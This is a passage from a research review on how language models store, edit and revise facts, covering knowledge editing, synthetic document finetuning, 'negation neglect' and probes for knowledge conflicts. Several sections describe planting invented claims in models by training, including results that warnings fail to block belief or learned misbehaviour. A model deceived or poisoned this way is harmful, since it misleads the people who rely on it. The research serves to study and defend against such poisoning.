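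Neither more ordinary finetuning nor a larger model reliably gets models to draw the consequences of a new fact. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) calls this failure the knowing-using gap. Models memorised new facts within a few passes through the data, but with full finetuning their accuracy on chained questions never exceeded 61 percent. Larger models still had the gap, and adding more facts tended to widen it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work showing that finetuning on "A is B" doesn't teach a model "B is A", and that models generalise much worse on reversals and syllogisms after finetuning than when the same information is in the prompt.

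### Training on stories and their consequences

If ordinary training doesn't require a model to use a new fact, developers can add training that does. SDF does this indirectly, by training the model on documents that discuss a claim in many settings. Gao and colleagues explicitly trained the model to use the fact.

The researchers first had another model, Gemini 3, write a background story explaining the change, such as how Robert Sterling became chief executive of McDonald's. The model to be edited then listed related facts it had already learned, such as the company's slogan, and combined them with the new fact into questions like "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A copy of this model answered the questions with the story in its prompt. The researchers trained the edited model to match the copy's output probabilities, usually without the story in its prompt, so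 it had to store in its weights both the new fact and the way the copy used it.

FictBio is a set of realistic changes in which invented people take over real offices and companies. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered 94 percent of multi-step questions correctly after story training, compared with 87 percent after ordinary finetuning. When a question combined two or three new facts and the model reasoned step by step, it scored 99 percent after story training and 38 percent after ordinary finetuning.

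Edits that strongly contradicted the model's earlier knowledge were less stable. On counterfactual edits from MQuAKE, a model trained only on final answers got 89 percent of multi-step questions right when it answered immediately, but 44 percent when it reasoned first. In one case, the model correctly recalled the edited claim that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, but then called it "fictional" in its reasoning and went back to what it had learned before. Training on the copy's written reasoning as well as its answers raised accuracy to 83 percent.

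Locate-and-edit methods had the same problem even on direct questions about realistic changes. AlphaEdit's success on FictBio fell from 96.5 percent to 17.5 percent when the model reasoned before answering. The model still answered 92 percent of questions about neighbouring facts correctly, so a general failure of reasoning does not alone explain the drop. Reasoning gives a model more chances to recall old knowledge that contradicts the edit, so an edit that works for an immediate answer may fail when the model reasons first.

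The stories also mattered, because when the researchers replaced them with bare facts, the copy meant to demonstrate the new knowledge sometimes expressed doubt about it. One response read, "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge, I have to go with it". A model trained on such responses learns to treat the new fact as an assumption for the current question. A story can supply some of the context that Hase, Hofweber and their co-authors find missing from edits, although a language model invented that context in these experiments.

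It is less clear how far story training teaches models to draw new consequences. The generated questions may cover some of the same related facts as the test, and the check with reworded questions doesn't rule this out. Shi found that CaKE, another method that trains on generated reasoning questions, improved only on questions whose answers appeared in its training text. Shi also tested a version of Gao and colleagues' approach on smaller models, using about five questions per edit and the new fact in place of a story. It scored only 34 to 38 percent on the harder questions. The FictBio questions that combine several new facts are better evidence of real inference, because each training question was built around one new fact.

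### New facts in the prompt

Supplying new facts in the prompt avoids having to store them in the model, so it can help separate failures of learning from failures of reasoning. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACK, a benchmark of 1,500 problems covering chains of Wikidata facts, programming and mathematics. The researchers broke each problem into the facts it required and asked the model about each fact ten times. They counted a fact as unknown if the correct answer was not the most frequent one. They then gave the model the unknown facts and asked it to solve the problem.

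The table gives results for the Wikidata questions. A response counted only if its final answer was right and its reasoning included every necessary fact.

| Model | No facts supplied | Facts in the prompt | Facts finetuned into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | Not tested |

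Putting the facts in the prompt made a large difference for the Qwen3 models, but finetuning made almost none, perhaps partly because it failed to install the facts. The Llama model gained little from either, and its reasoning often left out needed facts. It still gave the right final answer 34 percent of the time with the facts in its prompt. Feng and colleagues point out that a model can reason from an outdated office-holder and still give the right birthplace for the current office-holder's spouse, if both office-holders' spouses were born in the same place.

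Supplying many facts at once made it harder for some models to use the right ones. When the prompt combined the missing facts from 500 questions, Qwen3 1.7B's score fell from 83.6 to 22.2 percent, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8 percent. On the programming problems, o4-mini's reasoning included all the necessary facts in 77 percent of cases, but the model both included them and produced a working program in only 41 percent.

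Feng and colleagues conclude that supplying correct facts can make performance worse than supplying none. When the facts were simply added to the prompt for a single question, the decreases were within the margin of error. The large decreases came with longer reasoning or a retrieval method called MeLLo, and some of them depend on the scoring. With longer reasoning, Qwen3 1.7B's share of correct final answers in mathematics rose from 59 to 76 percent, but its combined score fell from 48 to 7 percent because its reasoning included the required facts less often.

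TRACK also doesn't distinguish new facts that conflict with a model's stored answer from those for which the model has no stored answer. It counts a fact as unknown whether the model confidently names the previous prime minister or names a different person each time. Many of the Wikidata facts were more recent than the models' training data, so both cases probably occurred. Comparing them would show how much of the difficulty comes from the conflict.

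### Revising beliefs during a conversation

Belief revision can also take place entirely within the prompt, with premises the model has never stored. Belief-R, an early dataset for this, gave models premises in sequence, where a later one could undermine a conclusion they had already drawn. *Belief Revision* reports that about 30 models generally struggled to adjust.

*AGM-Bench* tests this kind of revision against the AGM postulates and those of Darwiche and Pearl, using 2,400 synthetic scenarios and seven models. All seven usually accepted the new information and kept their beliefs consistent, but they systematically failed the tests of minimal change and also gave up beliefs unrelated to the new information. The AGM postulates allow unrelated beliefs to be dropped after a contradiction, but this is still a serious fault in an assistant that has to keep track of a long conversation.

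Repeated revision was harder. Models kept relying on information that an earlier step had retracted, and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. P-Mem also keeps retracted claims, but it records that they were retracted, which makes keeping them useful. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but deteriorated faster over several. Both date from early 2025, so current models may do better.

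The high rate at which models accept new information is not necessarily a strength. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out that in long interactions some information should change a model's beliefs, some should leave them unchanged, and some should be ignored. A test that always requires acceptance can't measure whether a model makes these distinctions. Logicians raised the same objection to AGM's success postulate.

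These results don't carry over directly to edited weights. When the old and new statements are both in the prompt, a model can compare them, so a failure to do so is a failure of reasoning. After a weight edit, no text records the change, and the model has to recall the old fact before it can notice a conflict. The typical errors also differ. In the prompt, models discard unrelated beliefs and hold on to retracted ones, while edited models often state the new fact but still answer related questions as if the old one were true.

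## Whether training can teach a model that a claim is false or doubtful

An editor who distrusts the second Cavalli biography could train a model on it with a warning that its account of his education is wrong. A careful reader would remember the claim and the warning together. If finetuning worked the same way, a developer could teach a model that a claim is false, disputed or out of date just by labelling the documents that contain it.

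### Documents that deny their own story

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Negation Neglect* with six fabricated claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated SDF documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was invented and that nobody should believe it. They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on each claim's documents and asked it 50 questions of four types. Some questions were meant to detect whether the model was only repeating the claim.

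| Condition | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 2.5% |
| Trained on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Trained on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The warnings prevented only about 4 percent of the increase in belief during training. The model mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in a prompt, so it could understand the warnings. Belief was similarly high when a denial came immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen3.5 model showed the same effect.

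Other labels did no better, including ones that called the claim fictional or gave it a 3 percent probability of being true. In the smaller Qwen3.5 model, belief rose from 12 percent to more than 97 percent with every label tested. Qwen3-30B-A3B also learned to misbehave from sample conversations, even though each came with a warning that the model should not respond like that. Some other models did not learn the misbehaviour.

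Two changes to the documents reduced belief in the false claims. When the documents also gave the true version of events, such as that Noah Lyles had won the race, the belief rate fell to 39.9 percent, and it was highest for the more plausible claims. Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked much better, with belief rates of 0 and 7 percent for the two claims tested. However, these were new documents that treated the claim as a myth throughout, so they differed from the others in more than the position of the denial.

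The 7 percent was for a claim about Brennan Holloway, an invented man who the documents said was not a dentist. The model denied that he was one in response to an open question, but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. Excluding words related to dentistry from the training loss reduced the rate to 1.6 percent. Training on a denial can therefore strengthen the association being denied, even when the model learns the denial correctly.

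### Why the warning has so little effect

Mayne and colleagues attribute the result to an inductive bias, meaning that training favours one solution over others that fit the data equally well. In their account, a model can fit the documents with warnings by treating the claim as either true or false, and training favours treating it as true.

They tested this on the smaller Qwen3.5 model with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained it on the documents with repeated denials and on answers to 150 questions about the claim. The original model wrote the answers, so they denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents as well as it did without the answers (loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12 in both cases), and it continued to deny the claim. In the second phase, they continued training on the documents alone,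 and the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly.

The first phase shows that a model can learn the documents without accepting the claim. The second shows that this solution is unstable but not why, and Mayne and colleagues don't settle where the bias comes from.

The way next-token training handles warnings may be part of the explanation. Suppose a document reads "The next sentence is false. Cavalli studied at Ohfgrgr." Training raises the probability of "Ohfgrgr" after "Cavalli studied at", just as it would without the warning. The model could learn to expect "Ohfgrgr" only after a warning, but if every document about Cavalli has one, training on those documents never penalises the model for expecting the name without one. In "Cavalli did not study at Ohfgrgr", by contrast, the denial is in the same sentence, just before the name.

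A model can also represent an association separately from the "not" that negates it. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined statements linking cities to countries in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 8B. A probe trained to separate true from false simple statements labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. It apparently detected whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". After supervised finetuning, the same kind of probe separated the negated statements correctly. Not all base models have this limitation, since those of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already classified such statements perfectly.

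Slocum and colleagues found one way to train a model on a false story without making the model believe it. They used chats whose system prompt labelled the story as false and told the model to pretend that it was true. Once they removed the system prompt, the model no longer believed the story. The same instruction was less effective in documents. Their written disclaimers had mostly failed to prevent belief, although the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

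Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the story as part of a role and kept it apart from its ordinary answers. A simpler possibility is that the system prompt already contained the story, so the model could write its replies without storing the story in its weights. A short experiment by Mayne and colleagues supports this explanation. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded it from the loss, and trained the model to produce a full document in reply. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. If this explanation is right, both methods only reduce the model's need to learn the claim and do not teach it that the claim is false.

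Prompt-conditioned SDF, the variant in which a model accepts whatever claim appears in a tag in its prompt, also fits this explanation. Sutradhar and Roger put each document's claim in the tag and excluded the tag from the loss. The model's belief rate on simple questions about claims it had never trained on rose from 9 percent before training to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000. The model had learned a rule for using the tag that it could apply to new claims. The researchers included some true claims in the training data so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, which suggests they thought a model could learn that too.

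### Harry Potter and other objections

One objection is that models are trained on a great deal of fiction and still identify Harry Potter as fictional. If training always ignored whether a claim was presented as fact or fiction, they should treat Hogwarts as a real school.

The reply is that many texts discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model does not have to rely on a label attached to the story. Mayne and colleagues trained models on a mixture in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more outrageous claims, the belief rate ended near zero. Clear denials elsewhere in the training data can therefore outweigh a story told as true, at least when the story is implausible.

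A model may also classify a story as fiction without being told to. In another experiment, a researcher trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. Adding denials to such documents did not noticeably increase this behaviour. The learning rate may have been too low in these runs, so the model might have learned the story less well.

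The effect could also depend on the kind of training. All of these experiments used LoRA. Changing the rank of the adapters made little difference, but the largest rank was 64, and nobody has reported a test that trained all the weights. Finetuning also repeats one story many times, whereas pretraining mixes it with a wide variety of other text, usually at different learning rates. Negation neglect might be weaker under those conditions.

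Documents interrupted by repeated warnings are rare on the web, so models may never have learned how to treat them. One could test this by teaching a model what the warnings mean with one set of facts and then testing it on new ones. Mayne and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with mixed or negative results. In an independent test, gabeorosan found that a model was less likely to believe a false story if it was attributed to a known fiction writer or denied by an expert, while a plain statement that the document was false had little effect. But the test used only one claim, and gabeorosan later concluded that the difference came largely from the wording and from the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim.

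Retracted scientific papers would be a more natural case, because a retraction notice often leaves the rest of the paper unchanged. In rough early experiments, Mayne and colleagues found that models sometimes gave a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, yet reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. This would mean the models stored the claim's status but did not use it. However, the models had probably also been trained on copies from before the retraction and on other articles discussing it, so the cause is uncertain.

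### What training favours when claims compete

Even without labels, a model might learn to favour one claim over another because it appears more often, fits better with other data, or comes from a more reliable source.

Leaving a falsehood out of later training does not correct it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) taught models false capital cities and then continued training them on text that omitted the affected countries. In one experiment with Qwen, the number of prompts that produced a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the matching true statements suppressed the false answers.

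Testing whether truth has any advantage is harder when correct and wrong answers are equally common. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once with an error. Researchers usually compare the correct answer with one wrong answer, which can be misleading. If the error could take any of ten forms, a model that only copied the training frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and each wrong one about 5 percent. The correct answer would then score higher in every comparison, even though the model had no preference for the truth.

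Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

A model that copied the frequencies would score 50 percent. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59 percent, and the three smaller ones scored below 50. When every error followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct answer, and the scores were between 47 and 49 percent after adjusting for answer length. In a separate experiment with a different false rule, which altered only the first multiplication, the correct answer had a small advantage. But these models generally learned a consistent falsehood about as readily as the truth. This suggests that a model would struggle to tell which of Cavalli's biographies is true, since they are equally coherent and neither has the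 random errors that might count against it.

Models do respond to the style of a text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, finetuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. When one version was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 63.9 percent of test statements, where 50 percent would mean no preference. The figure was similar when the test statements were also written like a novel. When the versions differed in spelling, the model gave the correctly spelled one a higher probability 59.5 percent of the time.

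Li and colleagues explain these preferences by consistency, meaning that models favour features that tend to appear in text that agrees with other data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and varied how often other texts agreed with each group. The model came to prefer claims from the group that agreed with the majority, even about people whom no other text described. The same method erased the model's preference for newspaper style over novels when other texts supported both equally, and reversed it when they favoured novels nine to one. This is good evidence that training on one set of claims can change how a model learns others.

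### Sources that have been right before

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) studied the same idea with tags that had no prior meaning. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

1. The model saw definitions of aliases, each beginning with one of two random strings, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.
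2. The model saw definitions of new aliases with both strings, but no questions or answers about them.

The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had the string that had previously been reliable. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the model had learned in the first stage to take in more from one source than the other.

The effect was small, and the researchers could not fully explain it. It appeared only when the wording put the person's name last. In one test, the model learned definitions with a completely new string better than those with the reliable one.

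A further result suggests that the model did not store the source as a label. When each definition began with the string, a linear probe could not tell from the model's activations which strings had come with an alias. The source seems to have affected how well the model learned a definition, even though the probe could not detect it afterwards. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the string, so whether a model retains a source may depend on something as minor as word order. This makes it hard to rely on training to preserve which biography named which university.

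Krasheninnikov and colleagues also replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not" and omitted the first stage. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on whom an alias stood for, but not when tested on that person's attributes, such as country of residence. Denying a claim within the sentence is therefore not always enough to teach a model that the claim is false, at least for a model of this size.

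A source's reputation made no clear difference to SDF, even in a much larger model, but it matters more in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information attributed to different kinds of source, and 11 of the models preferred both kinds of institutional source to both kinds of individual source.

### Storing "disputed" and "formerly true"

If a model can learn a claim labelled 3 percent likely as though it were true, putting the word "disputed" at the top of both Cavalli biographies is unlikely to work. The model would probably learn both universities but not that they are disputed. It would be better to state in a single sentence that Cavalli's biographers disagree about whether he studied at Ukopnwm or Ohfgrgr. The results for denials placed inside the sentence make this approach promising, but they cover only two claims, and a dispute requires the model to retain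 two possible answers instead of a single denial. The Holloway case also suggests that a model trained on such sentences might describe the dispute when asked about it and still complete "Cavalli studied at" with one of the names.

Evidence from real disputes gives little reason to expect models to store this status by themselves. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes DynamicQA, a dataset that separates facts that never change, facts that change over time, and facts that depend on one's viewpoint. Models were more easily persuaded by text in the prompt when it contradicted facts that never change than when it contradicted the other two kinds, even though the training data contained several answers for those.

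It should be easier for a model to learn that a claim was formerly true, because dates often appear inside the sentence, as in "Argentina were champions from 2022 until 2026". A model can still learn both answers and give the outdated one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies this problem. It counts a case as a conflict only if the model gives the newer answer a reasonable probability when the prompt includes a cue about time, which excludes models that never learned the newer answer. The paper hypothesizes that models often give older answers because those answers appeared more often in training, but it tests this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families.

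Training may leave some record of when a model learned something, even when the text contains no date. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned Llama 3.2 1B successively on six similar datasets about different named entities. Linear probes could distinguish early entities from late ones with about 90 percent accuracy. After further finetuning, the model could report, with about 80 percent accuracy, the stage at which it had learned about an entity. Differences in the model's confidence did not seem to explain the result.

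However, the order of training can differ from the order of events. A model might train on an article about Spain's victory in 2026 and later on an older one that calls Argentina the champions. The six datasets also described different entities, so the experiment does not show whether a model can identify which of two answers about the same person or team it learned first.

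## Whether the model's internal state registers a contradiction

The example of Niels Cavalli comes from an experiment by Pham and colleagues, who tested what happens when a model learns two conflicting answers about the same person. Their training text described 2,000 invented people. Half had two biographies that disagreed about a university or an employer, and the other half had one biography. They continued training four small models (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT 2.7B and Qwen3 4B) on this text. For each model, they also trained a clean copy that never saw the second biography of a conflicting pair. When a model completed a sentence about someone with two biographies, it gave the second biography's answer about half the time, so neither biography had a general advantage.

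### Two answers in the same weights

Pham and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and measured the entropy of the prediction, meaning how widely the probability is spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell similarly in the conflicted and clean models until about layer 40. It then kept falling towards 0 in the clean model but rose towards 1 bit in the conflicted one. The other three models showed the same pattern. They suggest that the prediction is settled early and the competing answer appears only in a model's last few layers.

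This late competition is good evidence that both answers are in the weights, but weak evidence that the model marks them as contradictory. If the model splits its probability evenly between two universities, the entropy is 1 bit whether or not the answers exclude each other. The experiment compared people with one answer to people with two, but it included nobody with degrees from both universities, so it did not compare compatible answers with incompatible ones.

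The timing is also uncertain, because the logit lens shows only what decodes into words. A signal of the contradiction could be present at layer 20 in a form that favours neither university, and the lens would not show it.

The researchers looked for the components that determine which answer the model gives by running the clean and conflicted models on the same prompt and patching attention activations from the clean model into the conflicted one. They used only cases in which the conflicted model gave the second biography's answer, and counted a success when the patch changed it to the first biography's. They also tried JUICE, a method that runs the model twice and adds an amplified copy of selected heads' outputs from the first run to the second. They repeated the tests with real facts from the DynamicQA dataset, after training the models on altered passages that contradicted some of those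 facts. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Best layer patched: invented | Best layer patched: real | Top heads patched: invented | Top heads patched: real | Top heads amplified: invented | Top heads amplified: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 14.1 | 68.1 | 47.8 | 96.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9 | 42.5 | 80.5 | 52.6 | 91.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5 | 30.3 | 97.8 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 68.4 |
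| Qwen3 4B | 58.6 | 27.4 | 92.1 | 35.4 | 83.9 | 48.3 |

Every intervention worked less well on real facts. With invented people, more of the selected heads supported only one of the two answers, so the researchers could more easily strengthen or weaken that answer on its own. Real names also occur throughout a model's original training data, where the researchers had no control over how often each answer appeared.

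Pham and colleagues then looked for a universal conflict circuit, a set of heads that handles conflicts about many people. They selected heads that contributed strongly to one of the two answers for at least half of the 1,000 people, which gave 5 to 27 heads per model. Patching these heads changed the answer in 5 to 52 percent of the invented cases and 3 to 29 percent of the real ones. They found no evidence of a universal circuit, and suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two answers and that the more strongly activated circuit determines the model's answer.

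They describe their search as coarse, and it was also narrower than the phrase "conflict circuit" suggests. It left out MLP layers and counted an attention head only if it promoted one of the two names, so it would have missed any component that registered the contradiction without favouring either name. The negative result is therefore evidence against a shared mechanism for choosing between answers, but it doesn't rule out a component that registers the contradiction.

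### Uncertainty about disputed and changing facts

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) built *DYNAMICQA*, the dataset that supplied the real facts, to look for intra-memory conflicts that no experimenter had introduced. It contains 2,500 questions about facts that never change, 2,495 about facts that change over time, and 694 about disputed facts. They identified changing facts by counting edits to Wikidata, and disputed facts by searching Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects for places where editors had reversed each other's changes.

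The researchers drew ten answers to each question from each of three models and grouped answers with the same meaning. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over these groups. The table gives the averages when the models had no passage to read.

| Kind of fact | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 17.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Changes over time | 17.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
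| Disputed | 19.0 | 12.4 | 10.4 |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models have more intra-memory conflict about changing and disputed facts, but only Mistral's averages fully support this. Llama 2 was slightly less uncertain about changing facts than about fixed ones, and Qwen2 was no more uncertain about disputed facts. Without a passage to read, the models got at most 13 percent of the questions about fixed and changing facts right, so much of the variety in their answers probably came from guessing. Guessing raises semantic entropy just as competing answers do.

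The three kinds of fact differed more clearly in how often new information changed the model's answer. When the prompt included a passage, Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer in 78 percent of cases for fixed facts, 61 percent for changing facts and 64 percent for disputed ones. Among changing facts, those with more edits were harder to shift (a correlation of −0.27), while semantic entropy had no relation to how far a passage shifted the model's answers (0.003). Competing answers in the weights could explain why some facts were harder to shift, but the edit counts come from Wikidata, and the researchers could not check how often each answer appeared in the models' training data. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, by one of the dataset's creators, concludes that the field needs new measures of intra-memory conflict.

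### Probes for a clash between prompt and memory

Most studies of conflict signals create a context-memory conflict by adding a false passage to the prompt. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, first asked Llama 3 8B questions without a passage to find its stored answers. They then repeated each question with a passage that either supported or contradicted the stored answer. They trained linear probes to tell the two cases apart from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

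The probes were no better than chance in the earliest layers. Their accuracy rose from about layer 8 and peaked at about 90 percent at layer 14 of 32. Another probe, which predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its memory, improved until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues take this order to mean that the model detects the conflict before it selects which source to use. A follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), also found the signal in the middle layers and lower accuracy in later ones.

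However, a probe could succeed even if the model never compared the passage with its memory. The main results use NQ-Swap, a dataset that makes contradictory passages by replacing the right answer with another name. The rest of the passage stays the same, so a swapped inventor might appear with the original inventor's birth date or nationality. A probe could detect that mismatch. It could also detect that the model assigned the new name a low probability, which doesn't require a stored answer to the question.

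Testing a probe on a different kind of task is one way to find out how much it depends on such details. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, trained probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then tested them on programming prompts. In these prompts, a note said that a function or operator the model had used in its own solution was deprecated, or named a replacement. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent in most layers of three Llama 3 models, except in the largest, with eight billion parameters, where it peaked at 80.65 percent somewhere between layers 18 and 21.

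The probe's labels recorded whether an answer had followed the prompt or the model's memory, although Bae and colleagues describe this as detecting knowledge conflicts. Every prompt contained a conflict, so the probe had no conflict-free cases for comparison. The peak suggests that a large enough model represents its choice of source in a similar way across tasks. The poor results elsewhere show that a probe can easily learn something specific to one type of question.

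Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, searched for conflict signals during reasoning in models that answer questions about images. In this setting, the image, the accompanying text and the model's stored knowledge can contradict one another. They distinguish an objective conflict, which exists in the input whether or not the model responds to it, from an effective conflict, which influences a particular step of the reasoning. An automated annotator marked the tokens where the written reasoning showed an effective conflict, and they tested whether a probe could identify those tokens from the model's activations.

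The probe correctly classified 88.7 percent of the tokens without a conflict but missed 46.6 percent of those with one. It was much better at classifying known conflicts by type, and identified 99.4 percent of those between text and stored knowledge. But the three types also differed in other ways, such as the length of the reasoning. One model wrote an average of 1,769 tokens when image and text conflicted, and 239 when text and stored knowledge did, so the probe may partly have detected the kind of problem rather than the conflict itself. The labels also came from the model's own writing, so a probe trained on them might detect that the model is about to write about a discrepancy, which is less interesting than detecting a conflict it doesn't mention.

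A conflict signal might also be a general sign that an answer is unreliable. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In Falcon-7B, these probes detected hallucinations with 62.6 percent accuracy and knowledge conflicts with 51.9 percent, about what guessing would give. The result suggests that the two signals differ, but it is less convincing because the probes were not good at detecting hallucinations either, and the two tests did not use the same questions.

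### How a model settles on one answer

A model could resolve a conflict between its prompt and its memory without representing the conflict. Some components could promote the stored answer while others promoted the answer in the prompt, and the model would output whichever answer was promoted more strongly. In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues proposed a division of this kind between attention heads, which they called memory heads and context heads.

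The division was unstable. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) asked Gemma 2B about capital cities after either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph of false evidence, and switched off one attention head at a time. Switching off one head raised the average probability of the false answer in the prompt by 13 percentage points after the sentence but lowered it by 17 points after the paragraph. Switching off another raised it by 11 points after the sentence and lowered it by 13 after the paragraph. Both heads were among the four most influential in the single-sentence test.

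The effects of switching off components were also not additive. After a coherent paragraph, the model gave the stored answer a probability of only 3 percent. Switching off the component whose removal helped most raised this to 12 percent, and switching off the best three raised it to 24 percent, but switching off the best ten raised it to only 14 percent. Li and colleagues explain both results by noting that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. For this reason, their method, JUICE, records the heads' outputs in an undisturbed first run. If the same head can support either source, it is hard to picture a later component comparing a fixed memory signal with a fixed context signal.

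Changes unrelated to the contradiction also affect which answer the model gives. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a 128-token passage about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. Pythia 2.8B then followed the false statement in 93 percent of its answers, up from 29 percent, although other model families responded differently or in the opposite direction. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the share of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points. In all the model families they tested, the logit lens clearly separated the stored answer from the prompt's answer only in the second half of the network.

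Fouilhé and colleagues also tested whether the models could recall each fact without a false statement in the prompt, a control that any study of conflict should include. Some of the smaller models seemed to rely on the prompt over their memory when asked about book authors, but they could not recall any of the authors. For capitals and official languages, recall was at least 85 percent in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, so those prompts did conflict with the models' memory.

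Entropy neurons may adjust how strongly a model favors one answer over another. These MLP neurons change the model's confidence while mostly preserving the order of the candidate tokens. Their outputs lie largely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. But a larger output in such a direction lengthens the final vector, and the rescaling step before the unembedding then shrinks all the scores together. If two answers score 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88 and 12 percent. Halving both scores changes the probabilities to 73 and 27 percent, so the first answer remains more likely.

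Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons hold back copying from the prompt. They used repetitive prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is", and replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5 with their averages. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons. Replacing the entropy neurons' activations changed the source of the model's answers more than replacing those of about 99 percent of the random sets, and the changes were mostly towards the prompt's answer.

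But the effect was tiny. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory, 2.5 percent switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3 percent for the random sets. Of those that had matched the model's memory, 0.4 percent switched, compared with 0.2 percent. Entropy neurons therefore seem to restrain copying slightly, but most of the choice between prompt and memory must depend on other parts of the model. Since every prompt contradicted the model's memory, the experiment can't show whether the neurons respond to contradiction or do the same thing whenever a model is unsure.

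When a prompt contradicts what a model has memorized, the answer the model does not give is often visible partway through the network. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, give the example of a question about when Britain's right to buy scheme began. The passage in the prompt gives 1980, but the model answers 1979 from memory. They applied the logit lens to 500 questions with such conflicts. In 282 of them, the passage's answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final answer. It disappeared in the later layers in 154 cases and stayed first until the last layer in the other 128.

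Ma and colleagues attribute the reversal to MLP layers that overwrite information from the prompt with stored knowledge. In Xie and colleagues' tests of edited models, late attention heads were partly responsible for a return to the original answer. No single type of component therefore seems to determine the final answer, although in both cases the answer could still change late in the network. A top rank in a middle layer shows that an answer was available, but not that the model compared it with the competing answer. Attention might simply have copied the date from the passage before the MLP layers supplied the stored one. Intermediate predictions also change during ordinary processing, as the researchers acknowledge, so the 282 cases would be more informative alongside a count of similar changes for questions without a conflict.

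### Words for falsehood in the activations

None of these signals has a content that a reader could identify as "this is false" or "these two disagree". Sutradhar and Roger looked for such content in their study of models that accept whatever claim appears in a tag in the prompt. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens treats an intermediate residual stream as though it were the final one. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the later layers would do to it:

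prediction at layer *l* = softmax(*U* norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

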